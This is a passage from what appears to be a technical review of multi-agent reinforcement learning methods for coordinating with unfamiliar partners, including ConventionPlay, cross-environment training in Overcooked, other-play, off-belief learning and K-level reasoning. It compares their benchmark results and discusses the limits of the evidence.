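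These results support the idea that a single best response often doesn't use all of a population's variety. However, the evidence comes only from simulated partners with fixed policies. The same procedure produced both the training and held-out partners, by giving each agent random extra rewards for events such as picking up a dish. The method did better when it used the whole history of a game than when it used only recent steps, but if a person changed strategy halfway through, the earlier steps could make it respond to the old strategy.

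*Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* builds something similar into one agent. A recurrent "manager" network chooses one of several skills based on the partner's behaviour, and a second network chooses actions to suit that skill. If both networks train only on the task's reward, the skills often become copies of each other. The second network therefore also receives a bonus when its action probabilities under the chosen skill differ from their average over all skills.

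### Partners who can follow some conventions but not others

A cooperator trained only with committed partners copies its partner's convention, so it does badly with another follower and accepts a poor convention even from a partner that would switch. Sriraman and colleagues' method, ConventionPlay, also trains the cooperator with partners that can adapt within limits.

In a workshop paper from May 2026, Sriraman and colleagues define a convention using two margins, ε and a larger δ. Two policies in the same convention must satisfy

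J(π, π′) ≥ min(J(π, π), J(π′, π′)) − ε,

so swapping partners costs them little. For two policies in different conventions,

J(π, π′) ≤ min(J(π, π), J(π′, π′)) − δ,

so they do clearly worse together than either does with a copy of itself.

Training has four stages:

1. **Train fixed partners.** Run self-play with many random seeds, 40 in the simplest task and 30 in the others.
2. **Find the conventions.** Compute the cross-play matrix and group partners whose rows are similar, meaning that they do well and badly with the same others. The designer specifies how many groups to look for.
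3. **Train limited followers.** Choose at least two of the conventions, but not all of them, and train a best response to fixed partners from the chosen ones. Repeat with other choices. With eight conventions there are 246 possible sets, and the algorithm starts with the smallest.
4. **Train the cooperator.** Train a best response to the fixed partners and limited followers together.

The cooperator now has a reason to test what its partner can do. Suppose a lever game has 20 rounds left, and the partner is pulling a lever worth 0.5 points. Another lever is worth 1 point, and a partner that knows this convention will switch to it after seeing the cooperator pull it. Following the partner earns 10 points. If the cooperator tries the better lever and the partner switches, they lose one round and earn 19. If the partner doesn't switch, the cooperator loses two rounds before it can be sure, and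 they earn 9. Trying the better lever is worthwhile if the chance that the partner knows the convention is above 10 percent, or above 40 percent with only five rounds left.

Sriraman and colleagues first tested the grouping by itself in a game whose ten actions were divided into four equally valuable conventions of one, one, two and six actions. Players who act at random coordinate on the largest convention 36 percent of the time and on each of the two smallest only 1 percent of the time, so most self-play runs found the largest. When test partners were spread evenly over the four conventions, giving each discovered convention equal weight in training raised the cooperator's return by up to 40 percent. Equal weighting still helped, but less, when the researchers specified the wrong number of conventions.

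They then tested the full method in three tasks: a 20-round matching game with eight actions, a meeting task with six landmarks, and an assembly task with five ways to build an object. Some test partners kept to one convention. Others were limited followers, trained like those in stage three but from separate fixed partners. The rest were scripted followers, such as one that keeps to a default action until it sees its partner choose another action it knows.

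The table shows rewards when conventions differ in value, as a percentage of the highest possible reward in each task. Even a perfect cooperator would score below 100, because many partners cannot follow the best convention. The figures after ± are standard deviations over five training runs. SyKLRBR is an earlier method that trains several levels of agents, each a best response to all the levels below, without limiting what the followers can do.

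| Test partners | Task | ConventionPlay | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Matching | 36.6 ± 0.6 | 37.4 ± 0.1 (fictitious co-play) |
| Fixed | Meeting | 60.6 ± 0.1 | 56.5 ± 6.2 (fictitious co-play) |
| Fixed | Assembly | 44.7 ± 4.4 | 44.3 ± 4.4 (SyKLRBR) |
| Trained followers | Matching | 52.6 ± 0.4 | 48.1 ± 0.3 (CoMeDi) |
| Trained followers | Meeting | 66.1 ± 1.3 | 53.7 ± 5.8 (fictitious co-play) |
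| Trained followers | Assembly | 53.7 ± 8.0 | 14.5 ± 23.6 (fictitious co-play) |
| Scripted followers | Matching | 17.2 ± 1.5 | 15.9 ± 1.0 (SyKLRBR) |
| Scripted followers | Meeting | 36.6 ± 1.5 | 27.9 ± 4.4 (fictitious co-play) |
| Scripted followers | Assembly | 58.6 ± 12.2 | 24.8 ± 20.8 (fictitious co-play) |

ConventionPlay did better with every kind of follower, by a wide margin in the meeting and assembly tasks. The scripted followers are the stronger test because they did not come from the method's own training procedure. In the matching game, however, ConventionPlay led by about one standard deviation with scripted followers.

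Part of the advantage is not due to finding better conventions. When all conventions in the matching game were equally good, the fictitious co-play agent scored 95.2 with fixed partners but only 65.9 with trained followers. In the assembly task, SyKLRBR's score fell from 87.6 with fixed partners to 8.6 with trained followers, while ConventionPlay scored about 83 with both. Sriraman and colleagues attribute failures in that task to a deadlock in which each agent waits for the other to commit, much as two agents that copy each other never settle on a lever.

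Probing wastes rounds when the partner can't change. In the matching game, when the partner was committed to the least valuable action, most other agents conformed within one to three rounds, while ConventionPlay took three to six. The delay barely reduced its average reward, because those rounds were worth little. But with fixed partners it earned 86 percent of the reward each partner made possible, while fictitious co-play earned 95 percent. In the assembly task, when all conventions were equally good, it also scored lower than fictitious co-play with fixed partners (83.1 against 90.0) and with scripted followers (70.8 against 76.9).

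None of these experiments involved people. Each task had at most eight conventions, and the researchers knew how many in advance. How much the method would help with human partners depends on how many are willing to switch and how long they take to notice an invitation.

### What theory says about the difficulty

The experiments do not show how much an agent must know about a population before it can cooperate with a new member. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations of Socially Rational Agents* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) studies this question for two players who repeatedly play a game with N actions each. The players may have different payoffs, and neither knows the other's. Before meeting a new member, the learning agent has recordings of members playing with each other, including their payoffs.

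Loftin and colleagues make two assumptions about the population. *Consistency* means that, whatever the other player does, a member very probably earns nearly as much over the game as it could have earned with any single fixed action. *Compatibility* means that two members playing together very probably earn about as much as they would in some equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both of them. In a common-payoff game, this means earning close to the optimum.

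Neither assumption is enough alone. If members are consistent but not compatible, even unlimited recordings may give the agent only inefficient play to learn from. Compatible members who are not consistent can punish an outsider for the rest of the game after a single wrong move.

Even with both assumptions, an agent without recordings can fail. Members might use a secret opening sequence of k moves to signal to each other what they want, and stop cooperating with anyone who gets it wrong. With N actions, there are N^(2k) possible joint openings, or about a million for four actions and five moves. If all are equally likely, the agent must have seen about 90 percent of them to keep its chance of failing the opening to 10 percent.

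With both assumptions and enough recordings, an agent can succeed without imitating members for the whole game. Loftin and colleagues propose that it imitate them for the first m rounds, until the pair has found a good way to play. It then commits to a strategy to which the partner's best reply gives the partner about as much as before. A consistent partner will come close to that payoff. This result requires members to be compatible within the first m rounds. With K recorded games and H possible sets of payoffs per player, the error from imperfect imitation is at most

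N^(2(m+1)) × H × m² × log K / K.

The amount of data needed still grows exponentially, but with m rather than with the length of the game. With two actions, the first factor is 4,096 if m is 5, but about 6 × 10⁶⁰ if the agent has to imitate for 100 rounds.

In a common-payoff game with known rewards, consistency makes the problem much easier, because the agent can commit to one lever from the start and wait for its partner to learn to match it. This requires no recordings. Loftin and colleagues discuss one standard learning rule whose expected total over T rounds with N levers is at most √((T/2) × ln N) points below that of the best fixed action. With ten levers, this bound is about 34 points for 1,000 rounds, but for ten rounds it is 3.4 points, about a third of everything the pair could earn.

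However, many of the partners in this section are not consistent. A stayer earns nothing with someone committed to another lever, no matter how long they play. Two copiers who keep swapping levers are not consistent either, since each could have matched its partner half the time by staying on one lever.

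## Whether varied partners are what makes the difference

Training with a population often makes an agent better with strangers. The usual explanation is that the agent has met more conventions, but varied partners also increase its state coverage, the range of situations it meets in training. A cook that has only played with copies of itself may never have seen a dish left on a counter. If a stranger leaves one there, the cook may get stuck even though the two divide the work in the same way. If poor state coverage causes most failures, a designer could prevent them without a population.

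### Failure without a clash of conventions

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, use a small game to show that agents can fail together even when there is no convention for them to disagree about. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of N buttons. Each button controls two bulbs, an even-numbered one that lights for a cat and an odd-numbered one that lights for a dog. Button 3, for example, lights bulb 6 for a cat and bulb 7 for a dog. Bob sees which bulb is lit and guesses the animal. The pair earns 10 for a correct guess and −10 for a wrong one.

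Bob can guess correctly by checking whether the bulb's number is even or odd, whichever button Alice presses. Yet when Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs separately in self-play, the agents succeeded with their own partners but failed with others. Each Alice had settled on particular buttons, so each Bob had learned the meaning of only a few bulbs. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random earned a perfect score with all ten Alices.

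Training with the random Alice helped because she eventually lit every bulb, even though she followed no convention. A population of Alices with different favourite buttons would help for the same reason, so a gain from population training does not prove that conventions were the problem. In fictitious co-play, the near-random play of early checkpoints creates many unusual situations, which may also be why they help.

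### Widening the states seen in self-play

Gessler and colleagues then tested the state-coverage explanation in the five original Overcooked kitchens. They trained ten agents with a modified form of self-play:

1. Pair the agents in every combination, let each pair play several episodes, and save every tenth state.
2. Train each agent in self-play, starting every episode from a saved state chosen at random.
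3. Repeat both steps, for ten rounds in total.

The agents train for as many steps as in ordinary self-play, and never with each other. Each one meets situations that other agents create, but gets no practice at working with those agents. These are the average scores:

| Kitchen | Ordinary: self-play | Ordinary: cross-play | Saved states: self-play | Saved states: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
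| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In the first two kitchens, ordinary self-play agents already worked well together. In the other three, using the saved states closed a little over half of the combined gap between self-play and cross-play, and no pair failed completely. Gessler and colleagues conclude that poor state coverage causes most of the failures in these kitchens, and that the original game is therefore a poor test of zero-shot coordination. They add that it can still be a hard test of ad hoc teamwork, where partners differ more in skill and strategy.

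A gap of 71 points remained in Coordination Ring, where cooks moving in opposite directions block each other. Some of the gap may reflect differences in skill, because some agents trained with saved states found a strategy worth about 300 points while others stayed near 200.

The test was also fairly easy. Each agent played with the same nine agents whose games had supplied its starting states, so the experiment doesn't show how an agent would do with a partner from outside that group.

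State coverage and conventions are also hard to separate when both cooks see the whole kitchen. Suppose an agent that always travels clockwise starts many episodes in positions from which anticlockwise is quicker. It may learn to choose its direction based on where the two cooks are standing. If agents from other runs learn the same rule, they stop colliding. The wider range of states would then have resolved a clash between two conventions by replacing them with a shared rule.

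### Kitchens that require communication

Gessler and colleagues designed OvercookedV2 so that wider state coverage would not be enough. In their experiments, each cook sees only two cells in any direction, and the required recipe can change after each delivery. Only one cook can see the sign that displays the recipe. A correct soup earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. Because of this penalty, a cook with access to all the ingredients earns nothing on average if it ignores its partner and alternates between the two recipes.

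There are three kinds of task, each with two layouts:

- **Grounded Coordination.** The informed cook can press a button that reveals the recipe to its partner, at a cost in points.
- **Test-Time Protocol Formation.** There is no button, but both cooks learn when a delivery is correct, so they could work out a code during the game.
- **Demo Cook.** There is neither a button nor feedback. The informed cook can put the right ingredient in a pot and leave its partner to draw the conclusion.

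Self-play agents scored roughly 145 to 195 with their own partners. They avoided paying for the button by inventing signals, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter. With agents from other runs, they often stalled or kept delivering the wrong soup. The table gives average cross-play scores:

| Task | Ordinary self-play | Self-play from saved states | Fictitious co-play |
|---|---|---|---|
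| Grounded Coordination, simple | −55 | −17 | 46 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | −12 | −16 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, simple | −81 | −55 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | −30 | −12 | 23 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 36 | 112 | 1 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 40 | 60 | 13 |

Saved states helped substantially in the simple Demo Cook kitchen, but cross-play scores stayed below zero in all four tasks where the cooks need a signal. Fictitious co-play scored highest of the three methods in those tasks.

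This is only weak evidence that populations solve the convention problem. A cook who does nothing scores zero, which beats every negative score in the table, so an average of 6 may mean only that the agent delivered few wrong soups. The score of 46 is more encouraging, but it amounts to about two more correct soups than wrong ones. The fictitious co-play agents also scored poorly with copies of themselves, between 22 and 95. They had trained with partners from only eight runs, and Gessler and colleagues suggest that a larger population might help.

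### One agent trained in many kitchens

If unfamiliar situations cause much of the trouble, a designer could vary the kitchen instead of the partner. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) did this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. Their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), uses ordinary self-play, training one agent with copies of itself across a very large number of layouts.

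The first test was a game where two agents start on opposite sides of a small grid and earn points while they stand on different green squares. In the fixed version, both squares are equally far from both agents. Agents in one self-play run might settle on "red goes up, blue goes down" and agents in another on the reverse. CEC agents trained with random positions for the agents and the squares, and never saw the fixed version. When agents from different runs were paired in the fixed version, CEC agents earned 0.931 of the maximum, compared with 0.955 for an agent that always responded perfectly. Self-play agents trained on that layout did badly together. Fictitious co-play did better than self-play in the fixed version, but failed once the squares moved.

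Jha and colleagues suggest that varied tasks teach agents general norms. In this game, one such norm could be to take whichever square the other agent is not heading for. A rule like "red goes up" is useless when the squares can be anywhere.

For Overcooked, the researchers wrote a generator that takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens and randomly places the pots, ingredients, dishes and serving counters, while ensuring the cooks can still make soup. It can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ kitchens. They excluded the five originals from CEC's training and trained every method for three billion steps.

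In the original kitchens, CEC agents had higher average cross-play scores than agents trained there with fictitious co-play and other methods. The researchers also compared them with Efficient End-to-End Training (E3T), a form of self-play that makes the partner's actions partly random and trains the agent to predict them. In 100 new kitchens, the fictitious co-play and E3T agents scored zero, while CEC agents could still cook. Extra training in a single kitchen made CEC agents better there but worse in the new ones.

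Jha and colleagues then recruited 80 people, half of whom played in Counter Circuit and half in Coordination Ring. CEC scored higher with them than fictitious co-play did (p < 0.001), although the fictitious co-play agents had trained in those kitchens and CEC had not. E3T, which had also trained there, scored higher than CEC. But people rated CEC above E3T and collided with CEC least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that CEC's readiness to adapt can lower the score when a person plays poorly.

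Neither CEC nor E3T trains with a population of partners, so an agent can learn to work with people without one. Varying the kitchen may itself discourage conventions tied to particular places, as it seems to have done in the game with green squares, so CEC's success does not prove that conventions hardly matter.

### Varying the kitchen and the partner

When Jha and colleagues first tried to vary both, by training CEC agents with E3T's partly random partners, the average cross-play score in the original kitchens fell from 131 to 28. The agents learned more slowly, and the researchers suggest that the agents needed larger networks and more training.

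Zhang and colleagues later had more success with Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), which trains both the partners and the cooperator across generated kitchens. They first tested it in a foraging game in which two agents must meet at one of two goals and stay there. When the goals were in new places, agents trained by ordinary self-play or fictitious co-play failed. CEC agents still did well with their training partners, but much worse with agents from other runs. With new partners and new goal positions, CEC agents scored about half as much as CECP agents.

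CEC's drop is good evidence that conventions still form when an agent trains in many environments, because the agents and the places were the same and only the pairing changed. Random positions rule out a convention such as "meet in the top corner", but not a more abstract one. An agent from one run might learn to meet at the goal further to the left, and an agent from another run at the goal nearer to the first player. With randomly placed goals, those two rules would pick the same goal about half the time.

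In Overcooked, CECP had the highest average cross-play score in the five original kitchens, although it had not trained in them. In 100 other kitchens that no method had trained in, the methods limited to single kitchens failed, and CECP again scored higher than CEC.

Zhang and colleagues also tested their agents with 73 people. They randomly assigned each person to Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring to play one 200-step game with each of six kinds of agent. CECP earned significantly more than CEC, fictitious co-play, MEP, CoMeDi and PACE, a method that rewards an agent for identifying its partner. People also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating. The study did not include E3T, which had earned more than CEC in the same two kitchens in the earlier study.

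CECP's lead over CEC in Overcooked has several possible causes. CECP's partners came from six runs, which may have followed different conventions, and included early and middle checkpoints, which differ in skill. Its cooperator also learned to predict the game's next state, which requires anticipating its partner's actions. CECP's cross-play scores clearly dropped without this prediction task.

Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the cooperator's internal memory to find out what the cooperator had learned about its partners. The classifier could identify the partner as an early, middle or late checkpoint, and became more accurate as the episode went on. It could not do this with a CEC agent's memory.

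The cooperator also acted on this information. In one Coordination Ring situation, a pot held two onions and a nearer pot held one. The cooperator tended to add its onion to the nearer pot when its partner was well trained, but to walk to the other pot and complete that soup itself when its partner was poorly trained. Zhang and colleagues note that the memory reflects a partner's general skill more than its particular intentions. Some of the benefit of varied partners may therefore come from learning to judge competence rather than to recognise conventions.

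### A more diverse population with worse results

A study by Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues found that the most diverse population of partners did not produce the best cooperator, so more variety is not always better. The study appears in *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026).

The researchers built their population with quality-diversity optimisation, which looks for good solutions of many kinds. They sorted teams of cooks into a grid of 1,000 cells by three counts: onions picked up, dishes picked up and ingredients put in pots. The algorithm then searched for the highest-scoring team in each cell. To save computation, it changed only the last layer of an agent that could already cook.

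They compared this population with four existing ones of 36 agents each, from fictitious co-play, MEP, TrajeDi and hidden-utility self-play. They trained a cooperator with each population using the same algorithm, then tested it with unfamiliar partners. The table gives averages over six kitchens:

| Training population | Variation in skill | Variation in events | Cost of swapping partners | Score with unfamiliar partners |
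|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play | 16.36 | 7.46 | 11.84 | 0.38 |
| MEP | 16.97 | 6.65 | 9.82 | 0.47 |
| TrajeDi | 16.24 | 7.24 | 6.59 | 0.46 |
| Hidden-utility self-play | 14.32 | 8.61 | 32.81 | 0.51 |
| Quality diversity | 4.77 | 10.34 | −8.55 | 0.24 |

The first measure is the variance of the teams' average returns. The second is the spread of the teams' counts of events, such as picking up a dish. A third measure, which combined events and returns, ranked the populations in the same order as the second. The quality-diversity population had the most varied event counts, and its cooperator did worst with unfamiliar partners.

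Hedayatian and colleagues propose that a population helps if it teaches the cooperator to form an idea of its partner during the game. To measure this, they let the cooperator play half an episode with partner i and the other half with partner j. The cost of swapping is

Δ = J(i, i) − J(i, j),

where J(i, i) is the return from a whole episode with partner i and J(i, j) is the return when partner j takes over halfway. A cooperator that has adapted to its first partner should lose something when the partner changes. The average cost was highest for hidden-utility self-play. It was negative for the quality-diversity population, which suggests that its cooperator followed much the same routine with everyone.

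Across the five populations, the rank correlation with the final score was 0.7 for the loss from swapping, 0.3 for variation in skill and −0.4 for variation in events. Five populations are too few to establish a pattern, since random rankings would produce a correlation of at least 0.7 about 12 percent of the time.

The drop in performance after a swap can also have other causes. The second partner takes over a kitchen it did not help arrange, and may get stuck because its own training covered too few states. The researchers can measure the drop only after training the cooperator, so it can't yet help a designer choose a population in advance.

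Two features of the comparison also affect the ranking. The test partners came from a procedure much like hidden-utility self-play, which favours the cooperator that trained with such partners. The quality-diversity population also varied far less in skill than the others, which included partners from different stages of training or with different rewards. Its poor result could be due to a lack of weak partners, which also hurt fictitious co-play in the checkpoint ablation.

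The result is still a useful warning about how to measure diversity. Counts of events can miss differences in convention, such as a cook's direction of travel, yet they do distinguish two cooks who share a convention but work at different speeds. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of action probabilities gives a similar warning, because it rated CECP's partners the least varied of four populations, yet CECP's cooperator did better than the others. That cooperator was also trained with more varied kitchens and the prediction task, so its success does not show that less varied partners are better.

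### What a population costs

A designer must also weigh the benefit of a population against the computation needed to train it. Strouse and colleagues used 32 billion steps, in 32 runs of a billion each, before they began training the cooperator. CEC needs three billion steps for its single agent. If each of CECP's six partners also trains for three billion steps, the method needs 21 billion, seven times as many. Zhang and colleagues report that each of CECP's two stages took about a day on a cluster of graphics processors. Once trained, CECP can work in new kitchens, whereas a population method limited to one kitchen needs new partners for every new layout.

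In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, Hui, Yu and colleagues (2026) introduce Scalable Population Training (ScaPT), which reduces the resources needed to add partners. All partners share one network, and each has a small separate module for choosing actions. If the shared network held 90 percent of a normal network's weights and each module held the other 10 percent, ten partners would need 0.9 + 10 × 0.1 = 1.9 networks' worth of weights instead of ten. The modules could otherwise all learn the same behaviour, so training penalises a module for favouring an action that another module chose in the same situation.

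Hui and colleagues compared methods in five-player Hanabi on a server with 128 gigabytes of main memory and 48 gigabytes of graphics memory. The server had room for only one partner each under MEP and TrajeDi, because each partner stored its own record of past games. It had room for eight under ScaPT. With 40 unfamiliar agents from ordinary self-play methods, ScaPT's cooperator averaged 11.39 points, against 6.69 for MEP and 4.22 for TrajeDi. The comparison shows how much memory ScaPT saves, but it is weak evidence of how well MEP or TrajeDi create diversity, because each was run with a single partner rather than a population.

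The researchers then gave all three methods the shared network and varied the number of partners. These are the average scores with the same kinds of unfamiliar agents:

| Partners | TrajeDi | MEP | ScaPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.71 | 7.08 | 6.18 |
| 5 | 8.38 | 8.84 | 11.35 |
| 8 | 9.86 | 10.48 | 11.39 |
| 15 | 9.01 | 8.25 | 9.10 |

Every method improved up to eight partners and did worse with 15. The scores vary considerably between training runs, so the drop may be partly due to chance. Hui and colleagues leave its cause open. Since they trained all their models for the same number of epochs, the cooperator may have had too little practice with each of the 15 partners.

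In another experiment, which bears more directly on whether variety matters, they removed the penalty for similar actions in two-player Hanabi but kept the shared network. The partners soon behaved almost identically. The cooperator still did well with them in training, but its scores with unfamiliar agents were low. Restoring the penalty made the partners differ and raised those scores. With a penalty ten times as strong, the partners became no more diverse and played worse with copies of themselves.

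### Separating conventions from situations

The Hanabi experiment shows that a cooperator can benefit from differences between its partners, beyond any benefit from their number. It does not show whether those differences helped by adding conventions or by creating new situations, because partners who act differently do both. CoMeDi's success with people in Coordination Ring could also have come from either effect.

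A more decisive experiment would vary the partners' conventions but keep the situations the same. In Coordination Ring, for example, a designer could save states from games between clockwise and anticlockwise cooks and start every training episode from one of them. One cooperator would train only with clockwise partners and another with equal numbers of both kinds, all similarly skilled. If the second did better with new anticlockwise partners and equally well with new clockwise ones, it would be hard to explain its advantage by starting states or partner skill. The situations would still differ somewhat, because partners also affect what happens after the start, but short episodes would keep the difference small.

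No experiment described here isolates conventions in this way with human partners. The studies by Jha and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues show that agents can cooperate better with people after training in more kitchens, and better still when varied partners and a prediction task are added. They do not show how much conventions, a wider range of skill, and learning to predict each contribute to the second gain.

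## Choosing one convention instead of preparing for many

Designers train an agent with a partner population because a stranger might follow any of several conventions. They can narrow the possibilities beforehand in two ways. If all designers use a training rule that leads to the same convention, their agents can work together without having met. If the stranger belongs to a group that already has a convention, a few records of the group's play may be enough to identify that convention.

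### Other-play

Hu and colleagues introduced other-play in 2020 to stop agents from basing conventions on arbitrary labels. Like symmetry-breaking augmentation, it relabels a partner using the task's symmetries, but that partner is still learning too. Training looks for the joint policy that maximises the average of

J(π1, φ(π2))

over all symmetries φ, each equally likely. In practice, the algorithm gives each agent its own random relabelling at the start of every episode.

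Suppose nine of ten levers give a reward of 1 when both agents pull the same one, and the tenth gives 0.9. Only their labels distinguish the nine, so every way of shuffling them is a symmetry. If both agents always pull one of the nine, other-play's shuffling makes their choices match a ninth of the time, for an average reward of 0.11. No symmetry moves the tenth lever, so two agents who both pull it get 0.9 every time. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, other-play agents learned to pull it and also got 0.9 with agents from other runs. Self-play agents got 1 with their training partners but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs.

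Treutlein and colleagues point out that the best response to a population of self-play agents is instead to pull one of the nine levers, which earns about 0.11 on average. The 0.9 lever earns nothing because these partners never pull it. If a share s of strangers use other-play and the rest use self-play, the 0.9 lever earns 0.9s on average and each of the others earns (1 − s)/9. The 0.9 lever is therefore the better choice if more than about 11 percent of strangers use other-play.

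In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues used the 120 colour relabellings and tested other-play with and without the card-prediction task that had already helped self-play agents:

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play with prediction task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-play on its own helped less than the prediction task, but the two together gave the best cross-play score. Without the prediction task, other-play agents with the simplest networks worked together almost perfectly, while those with larger networks developed different strategies. In one of these strategies, every colour hint meant "play your fifth card". This code is just as private as one that gives each colour its own meaning, but relabelling the colours doesn't change it, so other-play does not discourage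 it.

The 20 board game club members who played with a self-play agent also played one game with an other-play agent. With the other-play agent, they averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45 percent of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85 percent with the self-play agent. Two people played each deck, one with each agent. The other-play agent's team scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two (p = 0.004). The self-play agent came from an earlier project, so other differences in training may account for part of the gap.

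### When other-play has several answers

Hu and colleagues argued that two designers who share no labels can do no better than both using other-play. Treutlein and colleagues showed that this argument assumes other-play has a single best policy, which is not always true.

Their counterexample has two levers and two rounds. A match earns 1 and a mismatch loses 1, and the players see each other's first choice before the second round. Without shared labels for the levers, they can only choose at random in the first round. If they match, they can guarantee a second match by both repeating their choice or both switching. If they don't match, they choose at random again. When both players follow the same plan, they average 0 in the first round and 0.5 in the second. But if one repeats after a match and the other switches, every match in the first round leads to a mismatch in the second, and their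 second-round average is −0.5.

Both plans are optimal under other-play, and some training runs learned one while others learned the other. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that ties like this, rather than poor optimisation, may explain why plain other-play left a gap of more than eight points between self-play and cross-play scores in Hanabi.

They repaired the method by adding a tie-breaking rule:

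1. Train several policies with other-play. The experiments used up to 32.
2. Record games played by each policy and replace the labels with numbers in order of first appearance, so that only the pattern of choices matters.
3. Feed each rewritten game to a neural network with fixed random weights, which outputs a number. Average these numbers for each policy.
4. Keep the policy with the highest average.

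Designers who use the same random network tend to choose compatible policies. In two test games, this brought cross-play scores close to the highest possible. Treutlein and colleagues also proved that other-play with tie-breaking is optimal if designers can agree on an algorithm but not on labels.

They nevertheless concluded that this was the wrong problem to solve. The random network is itself an arbitrary convention that designers must agree on beforehand, and zero-shot coordination was meant to avoid such agreements. They considered a tie-breaking rule more acceptable if it rests on a natural bias that designers already share. A preference for simple plans, for example, would favour repeating a successful choice.

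Sometimes no tie-breaking rule helps. In another game, the players have different roles, so other-play can assign one of them to change levers after a mismatch. Either assignment works equally well, and the task gives no other reason to prefer one. Tossing a coin would avoid this arbitrary choice, but it earns less under the other-play objective, so other-play never produces that policy and a tie-breaking rule can't select it.

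Treutlein and colleagues propose that designers share only high-level ideas, not code, parameters or random seeds. They admit that the boundary between an idea and a detail is vague. The Yokai experiment by Wolski and colleagues partly tests this stricter setting. In it, other-play scored about the same within and across 11 versions of the code.

A tie-breaking rule can fail if it depends on labels that the players do not share. Hayler and colleagues gave language models a repeated game with five levers, which each player numbers privately. Claude Opus 4.5 proposed that each player start on lever 1. After a mismatch, a player would move to the partner's lever if it had a higher number than their own, and otherwise stay. If two players follow this rule and start on different levers, each sees the other on a number above 1, so both move and they swap levers. Each then sees the other on lever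 1, so both stay and they never match.

### Off-belief learning

Other-play cannot remove a private code that doesn't depend on labels. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by changing how agents interpret each other's moves. In the basic version, an agent chooses each action as if all earlier moves had been random but everyone will play well from now on. A hint that a card is red still reveals its color but implies nothing more, because a player who hints at random isn't trying to suggest anything.

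The researchers tested this in a version of the cat-and-dog game where Alice can quit for 1 point and Bob can decline to guess for 0.5. If Bob assumes that Alice used the light at random, he learns nothing from it and a guess is worth 0 on average, so he declines. Alice can then expect 0.5 from using the light, 1 from quitting and, as before, 5 from removing the wall. Agents from ten separate runs all chose to remove the wall and earned 5 with each other, while self-play agents earned either 10 or −10 when paired across runs.

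An agent trained as a best response to a random partner quits instead, because a Bob who acts at random would not use what he learned from seeing the animal. Off-belief learning treats only past actions as random, so Alice can still count on Bob to use what he sees.

In principle, this method has only one possible result in games where players take turns. On the last turn, the assumption about earlier moves determines what the player believes about any hidden cards, and therefore the value of each action. Actions with equal values get equal probabilities, so the player's choice is fixed too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier turn, back to the first.

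The argument fails if players act at the same time. In the corridor, there are no earlier moves to reinterpret, so off-belief learning is the same as self-play and can settle on either side. Treating the two choices as successive turns, with the first hidden from the second person, would not help. The second person would assume that the first had chosen at random and would have no reason to prefer either side, so both would end up choosing at random.

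Agents can recover some of the benefits of implied meaning by repeating the procedure. A level 2 agent interprets earlier moves as if a level 1 agent had made them, a level 3 agent as if a level 2 agent had, and so on. In Hanabi, level 1 agents averaged 20.85 in cross-play and knew both the colour and rank of more than 60 percent of the cards they played. Level 4 agents averaged 23.76, compared with 21.77 for other-play on the same network. With a partner that prefers colour hints, level 4 agents scored 21.78 and other-play agents scored 4.05.

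### Reasoning in levels

K-level reasoning is a simpler way to build up from random play. Level 1 is a best response to a random player, and each later level is a best response to the one below. Hu and colleagues tried it for Hanabi in 2020, training one level at a time, and no level averaged more than 7 points in cross-play.

In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained all the levels at once. Their version of the older procedure averaged 17.17 at level 5, while simultaneous training averaged 22.14. When they trained the levels one at a time, level 5 averaged 22.77 with the level 4 agent from its own run and 17.04 with level 4 agents from other runs. With simultaneous training, these scores were 23.47 and 23.16.

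Cui and colleagues attribute the improvement to training with partners that keep changing. Early in training, the lower-level agents act almost at random, so the level above encounters more situations and cannot rely on a private code. The agents trained one level at a time lost all their lives in about 20 percent of games with level 4 agents from other runs. They usually lost them by playing a card they wrongly expected to be worth points, which suggests the situation was unfamiliar.

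The full method, SyKLRBR, also trains a best response to all the levels together, giving the top two more weight. The next table compares it with the other methods. In the last column, the partner is an agent trained to imitate people's moves on the website Board Game Arena:

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With imitation agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
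| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |
| K-level reasoning, all levels at once | 22.29 | 22.14 | 15.86 |
| SyKLRBR | 23.40 | 23.29 | 16.59 |

Cui and colleagues describe their score of 16.59 with the imitation agent as the best so far, but they list off-belief learning at 16.00, while its own paper reports 16.76. The two methods are about equally good on this test. Both scored far higher with the imitation agent than other-play did, although other-play's cross-play score was only about two points below theirs.

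Starting from random play does not always lead to the same convention. In the game with the 0.9 lever, a random player pulls each of the ten levers with equal probability. Level 1 therefore earns an average of 0.1 from any of the nine better levers and 0.09 from the other. It picks one of the nine arbitrarily, and the higher levels choose the same lever.

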